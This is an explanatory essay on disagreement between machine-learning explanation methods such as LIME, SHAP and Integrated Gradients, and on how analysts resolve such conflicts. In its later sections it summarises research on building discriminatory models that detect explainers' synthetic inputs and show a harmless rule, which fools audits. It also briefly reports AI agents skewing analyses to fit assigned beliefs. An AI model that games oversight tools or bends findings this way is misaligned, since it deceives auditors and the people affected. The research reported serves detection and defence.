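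$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is how many places feature $i$ moves between the two rankings. Each of the four features moves one place, so the correlation is $1-24/60=0.6$. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Four features make six pairs, and the methods disagree only on the order of income and debt and the order of age and tenure, so the agreement is 4/6.

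These two explanations therefore score anything from 0 to 0.67, depending on the measure. Rank agreement is especially harsh, since a feature that moves from first to second place counts the same as one that disappears. The 2024 journal version of the study adds a softer measure, weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f}\left(1-\frac{|R_a(f)-R_b(f)|}{k}\right)$$

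The sum runs over the features in both top-$k$ lists, and $R_a(f)$ and $R_b(f)$ are the positions of feature $f$ in the two lists. Income and debt each contribute 2/3 to the sum here, so the score is 4/9.

The analyst also has to choose $k$. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) applied feature agreement and rank agreement to models that summarise text, starting at $k=2$ and allowing larger values for longer articles. No value is right in general, but the choice strongly affects the scores. For example, feature agreement is always 1 when $k$ is the total number of features.

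### What the measurements found

Krishna and colleagues used four datasets and applied the measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

| Data | Features | Models | Cases explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, records of criminal defendants with a risk score for reoffending | 7 | logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees | 1,482 |
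| German Credit, loan applicants | 20 | the same four types | 200 |
| AG News, sentences from news articles | words | an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in sequence | 7,600 |
| Photographs from PASCAL VOC | pixels or regions | ResNet-18, an image classifier | 1,449 |

The gradient methods don't work on the two tree-based models, so the comparison there covered only LIME and KernelSHAP. The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and on COMPAS they calculated the Shapley values exactly. Most of the disagreement they found is therefore not random error.

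For the COMPAS neural network, at least 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. These reversals may still be rare, since several defendants may be a small share of the 1,482. Average scores were higher for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures.

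Part of that difference is arithmetic, because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features out of seven. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 5/7, or 0.71. Random rankings would average 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement, but only 1/7, or 0.14, on rank agreement and 0 on rank correlation. On COMPAS, a feature agreement of 0.7 would therefore be no better than chance, while a rank agreement of 0.4 would be well above it.

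On the news sentences, the researchers compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so an analyst reading two of these lists would seldom find the same word in the same place. Random rankings of a 44-word sentence would give about 0.02, so the methods were not ranking words at random. Feature agreement was higher for some pairs and reached 0.61 between the gradient and gradient times input, compared with about 0.25 by chance.

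On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs mostly disagreed. This happened even with logistic regression, as expected, because only the gradient and SmoothGrad return slopes. An analyst who runs all four methods therefore gets closer to two distinct explanations than four.

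In 2022, the team suggested that disagreement might grow with the number of features. In the 2024 version, they tested this on two more tabular datasets, one with 128 features, and found no drastic change overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP had a substantially lower rank correlation with the other methods on the largest dataset. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression. This fits the idea that complicated models are harder to summarise, but the study did not test that cause directly.

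### Pixels and regions

The image results showed both the highest and the lowest agreement. When LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of a photograph, such as the outline of an object, their rank correlation was 0.90 and their feature agreement 0.95. When Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, their rank correlation was 0.001.

The unit of description can have this effect even if two methods broadly agree about an image. In a four-pixel image, two pixels might show a bird and two might show sky. One method scores the bird pixels 10 and 1 and the sky pixels 5 and 2. Another scores the bird pixels 1 and 10 and the sky pixels 2 and 5. The two pixel rankings are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1, but if we add up the scores in each region, both methods give the bird 11 and the sky 7. A photograph of 224 by 224, a standard input size for ResNet-18, has 50,176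 pixels. Neighbouring pixels often carry almost the same information, so their exact order matters little to someone who wants to know whether the classifier used the bird.

The gap between 0.90 and 0.001 reflects a change in methods as well as a change in unit. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch regions on and off, so they are more likely to agree than two methods chosen at random. The gradient and SmoothGrad give better evidence of the unit's effect, because they agreed strongly on the tabular data but disagreed on pixels, though the model and data also differed. An analyst comparing heat maps should first decide which regions matter for the question, then compare the scores for those regions.

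A single headline figure for these results is also misleading. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey write that Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. The original study does not report that median. It reports averages and distributions for each pair of methods on each dataset, and it never compares all six methods on images, because some scored regions and others scored pixels. A median across all these results would mostly depend on how many pairs of each kind it included.

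### When one method disagrees with itself

An analyst can get conflicting explanations from a single method. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a neural network that finds floodwater in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch of an image at a time and measured how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the area the network had marked as water. If the probability fell, the patch got a positive score for supporting the prediction, and if it rose, the patch got a negative score for working against the prediction.

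The procedure sounds simple, but someone has to choose the size and shape of the patch and what to put in its place. Schlegel and Hänsch tried squares with sides of 8, 32 and 128 pixels, irregular patches that followed the shapes in the image, and five kinds of replacement. For one group of images, mostly of wide rivers and large areas of water, three of the replacements gave three different accounts of the same network:

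| What replaced the patch | Role of water | Role of the background |
|---|---|---|
| The average background value | supports the prediction | works against it |
| The lowest value in the image | supports it weakly or not at all | supports it strongly |
| The same pixels in random order | works against it | supports it |

The physics of radar explains part of this. Water usually looks dark in these images, so placing a patch filled with the lowest value on dry land removes the land and also adds a false pool. Shuffling the pixels keeps their brightness but destroys shorelines, so it mainly tests whether the network needs continuous edges. Larger patches also got larger scores because they changed more of the image, and a large square over a narrow river gave the river and its banks a single score.

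Schlegel and Hänsch then tested the maps' faithfulness by removing patches in order, highest score first, and tracking how well the network still found the water. With the lowest-value maps, performance held up until roughly 60% to 95% of the image had been removed, depending on the type of scene, so the network did not need the patches those maps ranked highest. With the average-background maps of the wide-river scenes, performance collapsed within the first 30%. No replacement was the most faithful for every type of scene, but maps that ranked water above the background did better. This last result is weak evidence because the test removed water by painting it with the average background value and then checked whether the network still found water, so a map that ranked water first was almost bound to do well.

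A method that relies on random samples can give different results even with fixed settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and input, drawing 100 new background cases each time. For a neural network trained on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs.

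To judge how much disagreement is a lot, Hwang and colleagues also generated random artificial explanations and used the typical differences among them as a reference level. Almost no pair of SHAP runs disagreed by more than this level when they measured the distance between the two sets of scores, but 49% of comparisons for the borrower network did when they measured the overlap between the top three features. The reference levels for the two measures rest on different assumptions, so the contrast between 0% and 49% partly reflects how the researchers set them. But the 42.9% figure does not depend on a reference level, and it shows that small changes in score can alter the ranking when several features have similar scores. An analyst who sees SHAP and LIME disagree should therefore rerun each first, in case the difference is no bigger than that between two runs of SHAP.

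### Four global rankings from the same scores

Analysts often average local explanations to get a global one. The standard SHAP software ranks features by their mean absolute score across the training data. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers who used explanation tools. All ten relied on such rankings somewhere in their work, although some knew that the mean can hide rare but large effects.

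Suppose bankruptcy lowers the scores of two out of ten applicants by 20 points and doesn't affect the others, while income moves every applicant's score up or down by 3 points. Bankruptcy has the larger average effect, ignoring direction (4 points against 3), but income matters more for eight of the ten applicants.

Okeson and colleagues compared the mean with three other summaries of a feature's scores: the range, the range without the top and bottom 5%, and the share of cases in which the feature was among the top three. They applied all four to a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a mean of 0.43 but were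 in the top three for 34%.

All four rankings come from the same SHAP scores for the same model, so the differences between them don't mean that an explanation has failed. The summaries are useful for different questions. The range helps someone looking for outliers or errors in the data, and the share of top-three places helps someone who wants to know which features matter for most people.

Seven of the developers then worked with a model twice, first with the usual ranking and then with all four. Five of them treated conflicts between the rankings as something to investigate. One traced capital gain's high mean to outliers, and another, using a health dataset, found patients with an implausibly low diastolic blood pressure, below 20, which suggested missing or mistyped values. Several became less sure of their first account of the model. One said the rankings had "broadened my confidence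 intervals on how important each feature is". Others worried about the time it would take.

The study suggests that comparing summaries can prompt useful checks, but it doesn't show that the developers understood the model more accurately as a result, because nobody scored their conclusions against the model's actual behaviour. The study also had only seven developers, all of them saw the single ranking first, and the researchers had listed possible uses for each summary beside the charts.

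### Differences that would change the conclusion

Two explanations can have a low agreement score without conflicting. The refused loan applicant's income had a SHAP score of −8, yet the gradient for income is positive if the model favours higher incomes. Both results are correct, but sign agreement counts them as a mismatch. The data scientists who refused to compare raw scores had a good reason, which can also apply to signs and rankings.

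High scores can be just as misleading. Suppose an analyst is checking a model for racial bias. Two explanations have the same top four features in the same order, but the fifth is race in one and tenure in the other. Feature agreement and rank agreement are both 0.8, yet the analyst would flag the model after reading the first explanation and might pass it after reading the second. In the earlier example with income and debt, rank agreement was 0, but the analyst would conclude from either list that the applicant's finances drove the decision. None of the six measures accounts for what the analyst is trying to decide. Pairwise rank agreement comes closest, because the analyst can restrict it to the features relevant to that decision.

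The measures also don't account for the gaps between scores. Two features with scores of 10.1 and 10.0 can swap places after a trivial change, and rank agreement counts this the same as a swap between features scored 10 and 1. The measures apply only to explanations that score features, so analysts cannot use them to check whether a counterfactual or a past case conflicts with an attribution.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows that the right way to judge an explanation depends on what the reader wants from it. Patel trained a random forest on the same 1994 census data, then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band without retraining the model. With three to ten bands, the model's yes-or-no prediction changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people studied. SHAP's score for age typically changed by 2.4 to 59 times as much as it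 did between two runs on unchanged data. LIME's score changed by more than it did between reruns in only two of the six versions. The change in SHAP's score was not an error, because the model was receiving a different age.

Yet with both methods, the top three features for the typical person stayed the same in every version, so an analyst who only wanted a shortlist of important features would have noticed no difference. But what an analyst told an applicant about how much age counted would have changed, and the rank correlation, which was at least 0.979, would not have revealed this.

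## What do analysts do when explanations conflict?

When two explanations of a prediction conflict, many analysts keep the one from their favourite method or the one that looks right to them. The most direct evidence is an online study that Krishna and colleagues ran in 2022 with 25 people: 13 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and 12 data scientists and engineers from three American companies. Five of the 25 had never used explanation methods at work.

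Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts. The two charts in a pair explained the same prediction by a neural network that classified COMPAS defendants as high or low risk. Each chart showed the name of its method and the scores for all seven features, including age, race, sex and number of prior crimes. The researchers told participants to assume that the model had correctly predicted high risk.

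Participants first rated how much the two charts agreed, and 68% of their ratings were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree". Anyone who saw at least some disagreement then had to answer "which explanation would you rely on?" by choosing the first method, the second method or "it depends".

They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. Each method came up about 40 times, so the lower figure represents about three choices. The participants gave three main reasons for preferring an explanation:

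| Reason | Share | Typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| The method has a better theory or a newer paper | 33% | Integrated Gradients is more rigorous than SmoothGrad |
| The explanation fits intuition | 32% | It seems unlikely that every feature raised the risk |
| LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data | 23% | "I use LIME for structured data" |

People from industry cited theory more often than the academics did (42% against 25%), and the academics cited intuition more often (40% against 26%).

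Of those who answered "it depends", some wanted to see the defendant's actual feature values, some would have asked an expert, and some would have combined the two charts. One participant said the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline or understand the model's behaviour close to this input. That is the best answer, because the methods measure different things.

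The 14 participants who encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work described how they dealt with them. Seven (50%) used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with a well-documented software package. Five (36%) had no clear way to resolve the conflicts, and several of them hoped that researchers would offer guidance. The other two (14%) suggested measuring fidelity, or faithfulness.

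These percentages come from a small sample, and 12 of the 25 participants had also taken part in the interviews on disagreement, so the two studies are not independent. It is also unclear how the researchers picked the charts. According to the main text, they selected pairs with high disagreement, but according to the appendix, they selected the defendant who maximised the rank correlation between the two methods, which would produce the closest match available. Either way, the 68% is not an estimate of how often explanations conflict in ordinary work. The researchers also didn't establish which chart in each pair was more faithful, so the study can't be used to measure how often people choose the worse explanation.

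A newer survey suggests that habits have changed little. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. When choosing a method, 52.9% considered how easy it was to implement, 47.1% its popularity and 29.4% whether rigorous research supported it. 44.1% said one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. The survey did not ask about conflicting explanations, but people who cannot check an explanation's quality are unlikely to have a sound way to choose between explanations that conflict.

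### Do the rules of thumb work?

None of the three reasons in the table involves checking an explanation against the model. A method's theory helps an analyst understand what its scores mean, but it rarely settles which method to use. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, for example, are each supported by a uniqueness theorem.

A paper's date is even weaker evidence. A third of the reasons participants gave for choosing SmoothGrad were that its paper was newer or better. But SmoothGrad describes a wider neighbourhood than the plain gradient, so the older method is better for an analyst who wants to know the effect of a very small change.

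Choosing a method by custom is slightly easier to defend. Sex and the type of charge take only two values in the COMPAS data, so the gradient for either describes a tiny change that can't happen, whereas LIME and SHAP can switch such features between real values. A popular package is also easier to install and use correctly. But the industry participants chose KernelSHAP every time they compared it with the plain gradient. KernelSHAP suits someone who wants to divide the risk score among the features. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues on tabular data suggest that the gradient is safer for someone who wants to know whether the score would rise with age.

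The two participants who would measure fidelity had the best idea, since theirs is the only approach that checks the explanations against the model. But fidelity tests aren't neutral. Han and colleagues found that each test favours the methods that use the same neighbourhood of inputs as the test does, so the analyst has to choose a test that matches the question.

### Is intuition a good guide?

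Experts in lending or criminal justice know about the world rather than the model that an explanation is supposed to describe. Their knowledge is still some evidence about the model's decision logic, because an accurate model probably relies on features that predict the outcome. It also helps analysts spot bad data, as when one of the developers in the study by Okeson and colleagues noticed impossibly low blood pressures.

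Choosing the more sensible explanation works badly when the analyst is looking for a fault. Suppose someone reviews 100 credit models. Ninety rely on income, and ten rely on the applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. For every model, one method ranks income first and another ranks neighbourhood first. A reviewer who always believes the more sensible explanation will be right about 90 models but will miss all ten faulty ones, the ones the review was meant to find. An analyst who trusted intuition would likewise have rejected LIME's odd word list for the newsgroup classifier.

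Some people know they are guessing. One academic in the COMPAS study preferred KernelSHAP because it "better aligns with my guess, which is not necessary true".

Another participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Investigating the surprise is a better use of intuition than dismissing the chart as absurd, but the chart alone doesn't prove bias. Gradient times input gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, however much the model relies on it. If the data record a clean criminal history as 0, the number of prior crimes will seem irrelevant for every first-time offender.

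The analyst can test whether the model uses race by changing only the defendant's race and running the model again. If the output changes, the model uses race. If it doesn't, the model may still rely on race for other defendants, or on a feature closely correlated with race.

Intuition is therefore useful for deciding what to check, but not for deciding which explanation to believe. A strange explanation is worth testing on the model, and so is a sensible one if the analyst plans to rely on it.

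### Teachers, doctors and software engineers

To test how specialists choose between explanations, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, included one that was deliberately wrong. They trained neural networks to predict whether students would pass a course, using 110 features of the students' behaviour, such as how early they watched the videos and how many quiz problems they tried. After five pilot interviews, the researchers interviewed 21 university teachers of technical subjects.

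Before seeing any explanation, each teacher picked two features that they expected to indicate success and two that they expected to indicate failure. The teacher then saw three unlabelled charts. One came from LIME and one from SHAP. For the third, the researchers took another method's output and switched some features from signs of passing to signs of failing. Each teacher chose the most trustworthy chart for two courses. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of teachers:

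| Course | LIME | SHAP | Deliberately wrong chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped classroom | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The teachers chose the wrong chart 12 times out of 42, and picking at random would have given about 14, so their expertise gave them little protection against a false explanation. This doesn't mean they answered at random, since most of them agreed on LIME for one course and on SHAP for another. The result rests on only four sets of charts, and nobody knew how faithful the LIME and SHAP charts were.

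Swamy and colleagues concluded that the teachers trusted explanations that matched their existing beliefs, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The features that teachers had picked in advance agreed with their chosen explanation on passing or failing in only about 26% of cases. To establish that beliefs drove the choice, the researchers would also need to show that the rejected explanations matched those beliefs less well.

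The partial overlap between teachers' picks and the explanations doesn't show that the explanation methods are valid, although *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis that includes the same study, treats it as validation. The teachers were judging what makes students pass, which may differ from what the network used, and a deliberately wrong chart often satisfied them too. Despite their uncertainty about the explanations, 18 of the 21 teachers came up with at least one way to improve a course.

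Medical researchers often use doctors' agreement as a check in the same way. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a 2020 study of a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians ranked the key features before they saw LIME's explanation, and in 69% of cases at least two of their features matched LIME's. Asking for the ranking first was good practice because LIME's explanation could not influence the physicians. But this test would pass a faulty explanation that lists well-known risk factors and reject a faithful explanation of a model that had learned something odd.

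*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) used a firmer standard by comparing explanations with the known triggers of the events the model predicted. The methods agreed on the most important factor only 55% of the time, and their explanations did not consistently match the triggers. Even this standard reflects what happened to the patient more than how the model made its prediction. A model might predict an event from an early symptom without using the trigger, and a faithful explanation would then name the symptom.

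In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed three patient cases with several explanations of each and rated how useful the explanations were on a five-point scale. SHAP's overview of the whole model scored 4.5, counterfactuals 4.2 and LIME 3.1. The clinicians found LIME too technical for routine use. These ratings could help a hospital decide which explanations to display, but they don't show which one to believe when LIME and a counterfactual point to different features.

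Software engineers face similar conflicts when they use models that predict which files contain bugs. In 2023, Shin, Aleithan and colleagues showed 14 graduate students several explanations of the same files (*An Empirical Study on the Stability of Explainable Software Defect Prediction*). Depending on the kind of question, 10 to 12 of the students said their understanding of the prediction did not stay the same when the explanation changed. So the explanation an analyst happens to see can shape what they believe. But the researchers had also varied the training data or the type of model, so some of the differences between explanations may have reflected real differences between models. A logistic regression and a decision tree, for example, can flag the same file as buggy for different reasons.

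Roy, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between methods more directly in *XMENTOR*. Their 42 participants, mostly academics and software engineers, looked at conflicting results from LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, an attribution method that adds up features' contributions one at a time. About 85% considered differences in ranking the most troublesome kind of conflict. Then 37 of them tried a code editor plug-in that merges the three explanations into one list. Thirty-two preferred the merged list as their default view, and 11 valued seeing the explanations side by side. One was relieved not to have to "wonder which explainer to trust".

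The preference is understandable, but Roy and colleagues did not test whether the merged list was more faithful or helped anyone find bugs. They also recruited about half the participants through professional contacts and, before asking for opinions on the merging procedure, described it as a way to resolve disagreement.

Merging can also hide facts that the analyst needs. In the paper's worked example, the final list of five features includes one that LIME and BreakDown both scored at zero. A programmer who sees only that list cannot tell that two of the three methods gave the feature no weight. The plug-in lets users switch to the separate explanations, which a few participants wanted for unusual bugs.

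*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) reports that conflicting explanations confuse users and lower their trust, so they either reject the whole system or make a questionable choice among the explanations.

### When the chooser has an interest in the answer

An honest analyst can still end up with a convenient explanation. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a study in which researchers with opposing views on immigration analysed the same survey data and reported findings that matched their views. They had many defensible choices of variables and statistical models, and their beliefs could influence each choice. The paper found the same pattern among AI agents instructed to adopt opposing beliefs. An analyst choosing between explanation methods, baselines and settings has similar freedom.

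That freedom matters more when the chooser has something to gain. In 2023, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, examined how a company could pick an explanation that serves its own interests while remaining technically correct. It doesn't need to touch the model or the data, because it has three easier options:

- It can switch to another explanation method.
- It can change the method's settings. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, lets the user list which features may change. If the bank leaves race off the list, no counterfactual will ever mention race.
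- It can rerun a method that involves randomness until a convenient result appears.

They illustrate the first option with a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One counterfactual algorithm changed only the applicant's bank account status, another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 features. A fourth found no counterfactual. A bank could therefore keep a particular feature out of the explanation, or put one in, by choosing the right algorithm.

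The same setting can be used honestly. In the loan example, leaving missed payments and race out of the counterfactual makes the advice more practical, since an applicant can't change either. But an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know whether race played a part, because it shouldn't have. A counterfactual meant as advice is therefore poor evidence about whether the model is fair.

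Goethals and colleagues list several motives for choosing among conflicting explanations. A company may want to conceal discrimination or to blame an accident on something other than its product. It may want to sell something, for instance by telling job applicants that they lacked a programming skill and then advertising a course in it. A lender could also discriminate through its explanations, by offering favoured applicants small, achievable changes and telling others to double their income. These schemes are hypothetical. An auditor could look for discrimination of the lender's kind by comparing the size of the recommended changes across groups.

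Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting because they all want to find the fault, so different explanations give them more leads. When an applicant wants to challenge a bank's refusal, the setting is adversarial. The bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has reason to choose one that is hard to contest.

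Bordt and colleagues argue that nobody outside the bank can detect this choice of explanation. Complex models have many reasonable local explanations, and there is no single true one to compare them with. An examiner can check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, but the convenient explanation will usually pass that check too. An examiner with enough access to the model to do more can test its decisions directly and doesn't need the explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that local explanations of this kind are pointless or even harmful in adversarial settings. They say that if society is unwilling to leave the company any discretion, it should forbid opaque models for such decisions.

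The argument is strong when the applicant wants evidence of discrimination, because changing the applicant's race and rerunning the model is more informative than any explanation the bank chooses to give. It is weaker when the applicant only wants the loan. If the bank says that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, the applicant can aim for that income and hold the bank to its statement, whatever the bank's motives. The applicant still can't tell whether the bank knew of an easier way to qualify.

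### Can rules limit the choice?

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that the law could take the choice of explanation method away from the company. As a short-term measure, Goethals and colleagues want regulators to require companies to disclose the method and its settings. There would then be a record if a bank switched methods from one applicant to the next, or if it used a list of permitted features that omits race. But they accept that disclosure would not remove every opportunity for manipulation. A bank can truthfully disclose settings that it chose for their results, and an applicant without access to the model can't see what other settings would have produced.

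A stricter rule would make the bank choose its method before it sees the applicant. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system that enforces this for LIME. It works in three steps:

1. The bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. This works like a sealed envelope: it keeps the model secret but prevents the bank from swapping it later. The bank can commit to LIME's settings in the same way or make them public.
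2. When an applicant requests an explanation, the bank and the applicant each supply a random number. Together these determine the altered copies of the input that LIME uses, so the bank can't keep drawing new copies until it likes the result.
3. The bank sends the prediction, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant verify that the bank ran the calculation correctly without seeing the model.

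For neural networks with standard LIME, the bank needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the applicant needed 0.12 seconds to check it. This is fast enough for individual loan decisions, at least for the relatively small models in the experiments.

The system blocks all three options Goethals and colleagues describe, but only after the bank commits to its settings. Before that, the bank could try hundreds of settings on old applications and commit to the one for which race appears least often in the explanations. The proof would then confirm that the bank had followed the rules it chose. The proof also can't show that LIME is faithful, only that the bank ran LIME properly.

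Someone other than the bank therefore needs to choose the method. Goethals and colleagues propose that governments agree on standards for each type of case and give the people affected a say, and that independent auditors check compliance. Such standards make more sense than one compulsory method, because a refused applicant who wants advice and a regulator looking for bias need different explanations. Experts disagree on the remaining technical choices, such as the background cases for SHAP, and the proposal leaves open who would settle them.

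Honest analysts can use the same idea with almost no extra work. Before running anything, the bank's analyst can write down the question, the method that answers it, the baseline and the result that would count as a problem. If a second method later gives a more welcome answer, the analyst will have to explain why it should replace the first.

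## Does agreement between methods show that an explanation is right?

When two explanation methods rank the same feature first, an analyst will usually trust the result more than if only one had. The reasoning is that methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. For example, LIME might rank missed payments first because of an unlucky draw of altered inputs. Integrated Gradients makes no random draws, so if it also ranks missed payments first, LIME's result is unlikely to be due to an unlucky draw.

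Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes scientists using several means to "triangulate" on the same phenomenon, a tradition he traces to Aristotle. For example, experimenters studying Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, changed the liquid, the container and the kind of particle. The jittering continued, so it didn't depend on any particular one of them.

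The argument works only if the methods are independent. *The Multiple Dimensions of Multiple Determination* (Coko, 2020) defines the strategy as establishing one result by multiple, independent procedures. Wimsatt makes the same point by opening his chapter with a line from the biologist Richard Levins: "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Explanation methods are independent if, once we know whether the model uses a feature, learning that one method is wrong about it doesn't help us predict whether another is wrong too. Good methods will still often agree because they respond to the same model, but their errors must be unrelated.

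### What a second method adds

Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a model uses a certain feature. An explanation method flags the feature with probability 0.8 if the model uses it and 0.3 if the model doesn't. After one flag, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{used}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}=0.73$$

Other results follow from the same rule, if every method has these error rates:

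| What the analyst learns | Probability that the model uses the feature |
|---|---|
| One method flags it | 0.73 |
| Two independent methods flag it | 0.88 |
| A method and its near-copy both flag it | 0.73 |
| One of two independent methods flags it and the other doesn't | 0.43 |
| At least one of six independent methods flags it | 0.53 |
| Exactly one of six independent methods flags it | 0.005 |

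The near-copy adds nothing because it flags the feature whenever the original does, whether or not the model uses it.

The last two rows show how selective reporting can mislead. Even if the model ignores the feature, six methods have a $1-0.7^6=0.88$ chance of producing at least one false alarm, so learning that at least one method flagged the feature barely changes the odds that the model uses it. If exactly one flagged it, the feature is almost certainly unused, because the other five didn't flag it. Someone who wanted to make a credit model look biased could show the one chart that flags the applicant's neighbourhood and leave out the other five.

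Two methods that share no code can also make the same mistakes, because some features are likely to produce errors in both. Suppose a third of unused features closely resemble a feature that the model does use. Each method flags 80% of these lookalikes but only 5% of the other unused features, so its overall false-alarm rate is still 0.3. If both methods flag a feature, the probability that the model uses it is now 0.75 instead of 0.88, even if the methods' errors are independent within each group of features.

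Very high agreement can mean that two methods share their mistakes. With the error rates above, two independent methods would agree on 68% of used features and 58% of unused ones, or 63% on average. If they agree on 95% of features, either both are far more accurate than the analyst assumed or they make the same mistakes.

### Why explanation methods share mistakes

Methods with different names can do the same calculation. Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If such a network adds no constants, halving the input halves the output. The gradient is then the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, so Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as gradient times input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that DeepLIFT and one version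 of layer-wise relevance propagation also reduce to gradient times input on these networks. An analyst who ran all four methods on such a network would get the same scores from each.

Real networks usually add constants, so Integrated Gradients and gradient times input match less closely. Even so, the strong agreement Krishna and colleagues measured between them counts as little more than one piece of evidence.

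A shared baseline can also make methods agree. Gradient times input gives a score of zero to a clean criminal history recorded as 0, and so do Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and LIME when 0 is also the baseline or the "off" value. All four scores will then imply that the clean record had no effect, even if it was the reason the model rated the person low risk.

LIME and SHAP also rely on altered copies of the original case. Many of these copies don't look like real cases, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built models that discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP then mostly described the harmless rule.

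They tested the attack on three datasets, each with an original model that used only race or gender. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack moved the credit from that feature to a single harmless one.

| Dataset | Feature that made the decisions | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, criminal defendants | race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates in American communities | race | 100% | 100% |
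| German loan applicants | gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. When the harmless rule used two features instead of one, the attack removed race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. The models built to fool SHAP also matched the original discriminatory decisions on only 75% to 91% of real cases, while those built to fool LIME matched them on all real cases.

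Running both methods gives some protection. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so the two would have disagreed and given an analyst reason to investigate. But models built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME as well, leaving the analyst with two reassuring charts. Counting real decisions by race would have been better than either chart, because the original COMPAS model rated every African-American defendant high risk and nobody else. Researchers are still working on defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one.

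### Does the explanation change when the model changes?

The earlier example of guided backpropagation, which gave similar heat maps even for a network with random weights, comes from a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues. They proposed two checks of whether an explanation depends on what a model has learned. In the first, they randomised a trained network's weights in stages, from the output layer back to the input, and compared each new heat map with the original. In the second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network could only guess on new images, so its explanations should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

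The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, failed. An edge detector, a standard program that finds outlines in an image, produced pictures very similar to those from guided backpropagation without using any model. An analyst who sees guided backpropagation and another method both highlight a bird's outline might therefore have confirmed only that the photograph contains a bird, not how the model recognises birds.

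The bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But when they compared the maps with the plus and minus signs kept, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply by the input, so their maps can keep the object's shape even when the gradient is meaningless. Two such maps can therefore look alike to a person for reasons that have little to do with the model.

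### Objections to the randomisation checks

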